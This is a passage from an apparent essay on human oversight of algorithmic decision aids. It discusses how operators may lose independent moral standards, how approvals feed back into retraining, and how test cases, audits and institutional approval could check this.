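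Green then argues that these oversight policies do harm because they make flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion. Human oversight also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detectives, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

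Green's critique is most relevant to moral deskilling where it discusses algorithms that omit an essential consideration. Policymakers often expect people to correct for the omission by overriding the algorithm. Green doubts that they can, because people give more weight to whatever an algorithm highlights, and concludes that an agency should either add the missing consideration or stop using the algorithm.

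One good reply is that much of the evidence that people override badly comes from experiments on prediction, which count an override as bad if it makes the prediction worse. By that standard, the nurse who moves a patient with a kidney stone up the queue has made a mistake. Researchers may therefore have undercounted good overrides, though this doesn't excuse the judges who treated Black defendants more harshly. A second is that the evidence that people overweight risk includes Green and Chen's own experiment, which is open to other explanations. A third is that the child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado did better than Green's general conclusion would suggest.

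An aid also can't include every missing consideration when nobody can list them all beforehand, and giving it up can do harm. Under Green's scheme, humans should decide alone by default where a decision needs a lot of human discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, but an agency may add the algorithm if rigorous research shows that it improves decisions. The Colorado trial, which found a fall in injuries to children, is roughly the kind of research Green wants. But it doesn't show that the workers would still notice in ten years what the score leaves out.

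Filler offers a different reply from military ethics in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, arguing that humans can control a machine without interrupting it at the last second. Commanders also exercise judgement when they design, authorise and limit a system, and they remain responsible for what it does, just as a captain who was asleep during a collision remains responsible for the ship. In Filler's view, an accountability gap appears only if an institution chooses to allow one. Filler adds that refusing to use AI has a moral downside when AI could reasonably reduce civilian deaths.

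Making the judgement at an earlier stage makes sense for fast weapons, and Green wants something similar for government agencies. But the people who set the limits also need independent standards, and some of them will have spent years approving a machine's lists before being promoted. Holding a commander responsible gives her a strong reason to judge well. That may be enough if she has only stopped making an effort, but it cannot restore standards she has lost.

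### When approvals train the next version

Operators' decisions can also shape the system itself, if its supplier records them and trains the next version on them.

Suppose the triage tool's supplier trains a new version to reproduce the nurses' final decisions, with patients' pain scores included in the data. In the first year, nurses raised the priority of 30 of the 50 patients in severe pain. A version trained on those decisions would usually give such patients a higher priority, correcting the original tool's omission of pain. By the third year, nurses raised the priority of only ten of the 50, so a version trained on those records would usually leave such patients' priority unchanged. Nurses would then see even fewer recommendations that account for pain, and their approvals would be used to train the next version. Each version would still appear more accurate than the last when tested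 against the nurses' decisions.

Systems that learn from outcomes can develop a milder form of this loop. The Allegheny County tool predicts whether children will be removed from their homes, which is much more likely if a worker has investigated the family. If high scores lead workers to investigate some families more often, they will probably find more grounds for removal among those families, and the data used to retrain the tool will seem to confirm its earlier scores.

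The neuroscientists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested part of the loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). People briefly saw a group of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" about 53 percent of the time, a slight bias. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, answering "sad" about 65 percent of the time. When new participants worked with this algorithm, the share of "sad" among their own first answers rose from about 50 to 56 percent. The bias did not grow this way when people saw other people's answers instead.

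In another of their experiments, people who looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, mostly white men, became more likely to pick a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants often underestimated how much an AI had influenced them, as did Green and Chen's participants. The loop can also improve people's judgment, since those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

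These experiments demonstrate that an algorithm can amplify a small human bias and pass it back to people, but they don't show that the same would happen with moral priorities. The questions about faces had right answers, the participants had no professional experience to draw on, and the effects appeared within a single session. Glickman and Sharot also didn't retrain the algorithm on the new participants' answers, so they didn't test whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

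A supplier can weaken the loop by training only on judgements that operators recorded before they saw the tool's output. This removes the direct influence of each recommendation, but operators are still influenced by the thousands they have already seen. Keeping a set of decisions from before the tool arrived and checking every new version against them would also help. Those decisions contain the prejudices of their time, so a difference from them would be a reason to look closer, not proof of a fault.

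### Who else could do the checking?

People who have never used the aid are the most obvious independent check. A hospital could ask nurses from elsewhere to judge some of its patients' files without seeing the tool's output. But if it chose 100 of the 1,000 patients at random, these nurses would see only about five of the 50 errors, and they would disagree with their colleagues about many other patients for ordinary reasons. The hospital could send them only the files of patients in severe pain, but only if it already knew what the tool leaves out. Nurses who have never used the aid will also become rarer, and one employed only as a reviewer would stop treating patients and might lose skill as a result.

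Test cases are far more efficient. The hospital could write fictional files in which the patient's pain makes the tool's recommendation wrong, and mix them into a training exercise. In the example, nurses override 60 percent of such recommendations in the first year and 20 percent in the third. About 20 test cases in each of those years would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall that large, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

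Suppose instead that auditors reviewed only real recommendations that nurses had accepted. In the first year, 20 of 950 were wrong (2.1 percent), and in the third, 40 of 980 were wrong (4.1 percent). Auditors would have to review about 1,200 accepted recommendations from each year to detect this difference as reliably.

The main weakness of test cases is that someone has to decide the right answers and think of the conflicts to test. Nurses could keep passing a test about pain while no longer noticing when a patient has nobody at home. They may also learn to recognise the test cases, or treat pain as the one exception they have to remember. A panel of experienced nurses could reduce these problems by writing new cases every year, preferably starting before the tool arrives.

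Audits of outcomes can find harms that no panel thought of, but only if somebody records them. Hospitals record deaths and admissions, which are close to what the tool predicts, but they rarely record that a patient spent three hours in agony and then went home. An audit also can't show what would have happened if the nurse had decided differently, so it too depends on someone's judgement.

The people affected know much that an audit would miss, and they have never worked with the tool. Complaints and appeals let them report what the tool left out. But Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. In the lawsuit over nursing-home care, the families allege that about 0.2 percent of denied patients appealed. If the patients whom the triage tool wrongly ranks low complained at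 that rate, the 40 uncorrected errors per 1,000 patients would lead to one complaint per 12,500 patients. Some people can't complain at all, such as a small child or a family killed in an air strike. The person who hears an appeal may also have worked with the same aid for years.

Green proposes instead to move the main check from individuals to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with lay people and then move to professionals. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, it has required city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

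This would stop some bad systems from ever reaching an operator, which training operators cannot do. It would also make it harder for leaders to blame the operator. But experiments before adoption involve people who have hardly used the aid, so they can't detect a change that takes years. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring, including whether an algorithm erodes its users' moral agency. Green doesn't propose a way to measure this, but repeated test cases could provide one.

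Institutions also have their own objectives. An insurer that profits from short stays is a poor judge of whether its staff have become too willing to end them, and Hovd's account of drone warfare describes an institution that had stopped asking the right question. So an outside body would need to write the test cases and publish the results. That seems feasible for hospitals and child-protection offices. An army could hardly publish its cases, but it could let a parliamentary committee or a military court see them.

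### What if the shift is an improvement?

Operators' original standards may not deserve protection. The Colorado teams without a score were harsher on Black families than on others, and the Kentucky judges were harsher on Black defendants. Requiring overseers to keep their independent standards also preserves prejudices like these. An aid that moved people away from such habits would benefit them and everyone else.

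In the triage example, the number of sound recommendations that nurses override falls from 20 to 10. Suppose that in the first year the nurses moved 10 patients down the list because those patients looked drunk or homeless, and that by the third year they had stopped. Using the tool would then have corrected a prejudice but also led the same nurses to overlook pain, leaving 10 patients a year better off and 20 worse off. Both changes would appear together as a reassuring rise in the agreement rate.

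It isn't clear who could tell these changes apart. The nurses may not notice either. The supplier will probably judge by the objective, under which both would count as progress. The hospital's managers like the shorter queues. Patients know how long they waited, but not whether someone else in the same condition waited less. Even nurses who have never used the tool may share the old prejudice against people who look homeless and regard its disappearance as a loss of experience.

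A test could distinguish many of the good changes from the bad without relying on any of them to say which are which. Researchers would write pairs of patient files that differ only in race, apparent homelessness, level of pain or some other single respect, and ask nurses to set priorities without the tool. If experienced users respond less to homelessness than other nurses do but just as much to pain, the tool has probably improved their judgement. If they respond less to both, it has made them more indifferent in general.

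The test works because almost everyone agrees that pain should count in triage and that looking homeless should not. People disagree more about other considerations, such as a defendant's youth. The Virginia judges who gave young defendants shorter sentences than the risk score implied were showing mercy or ignoring a danger to the public, depending on one's view of punishment. If later judges stopped giving them shorter sentences, a researcher could measure the change precisely and still not know whether to call it deskilling. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one could read the AI Act's concern with automation bias as a choice to tolerate human error, so long as power over decisions does not pass to machines. On that view, legislators should decide how much a defendant's youth matters after an open debate, rather than find out years later that judges have changed their minds because of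 a score.
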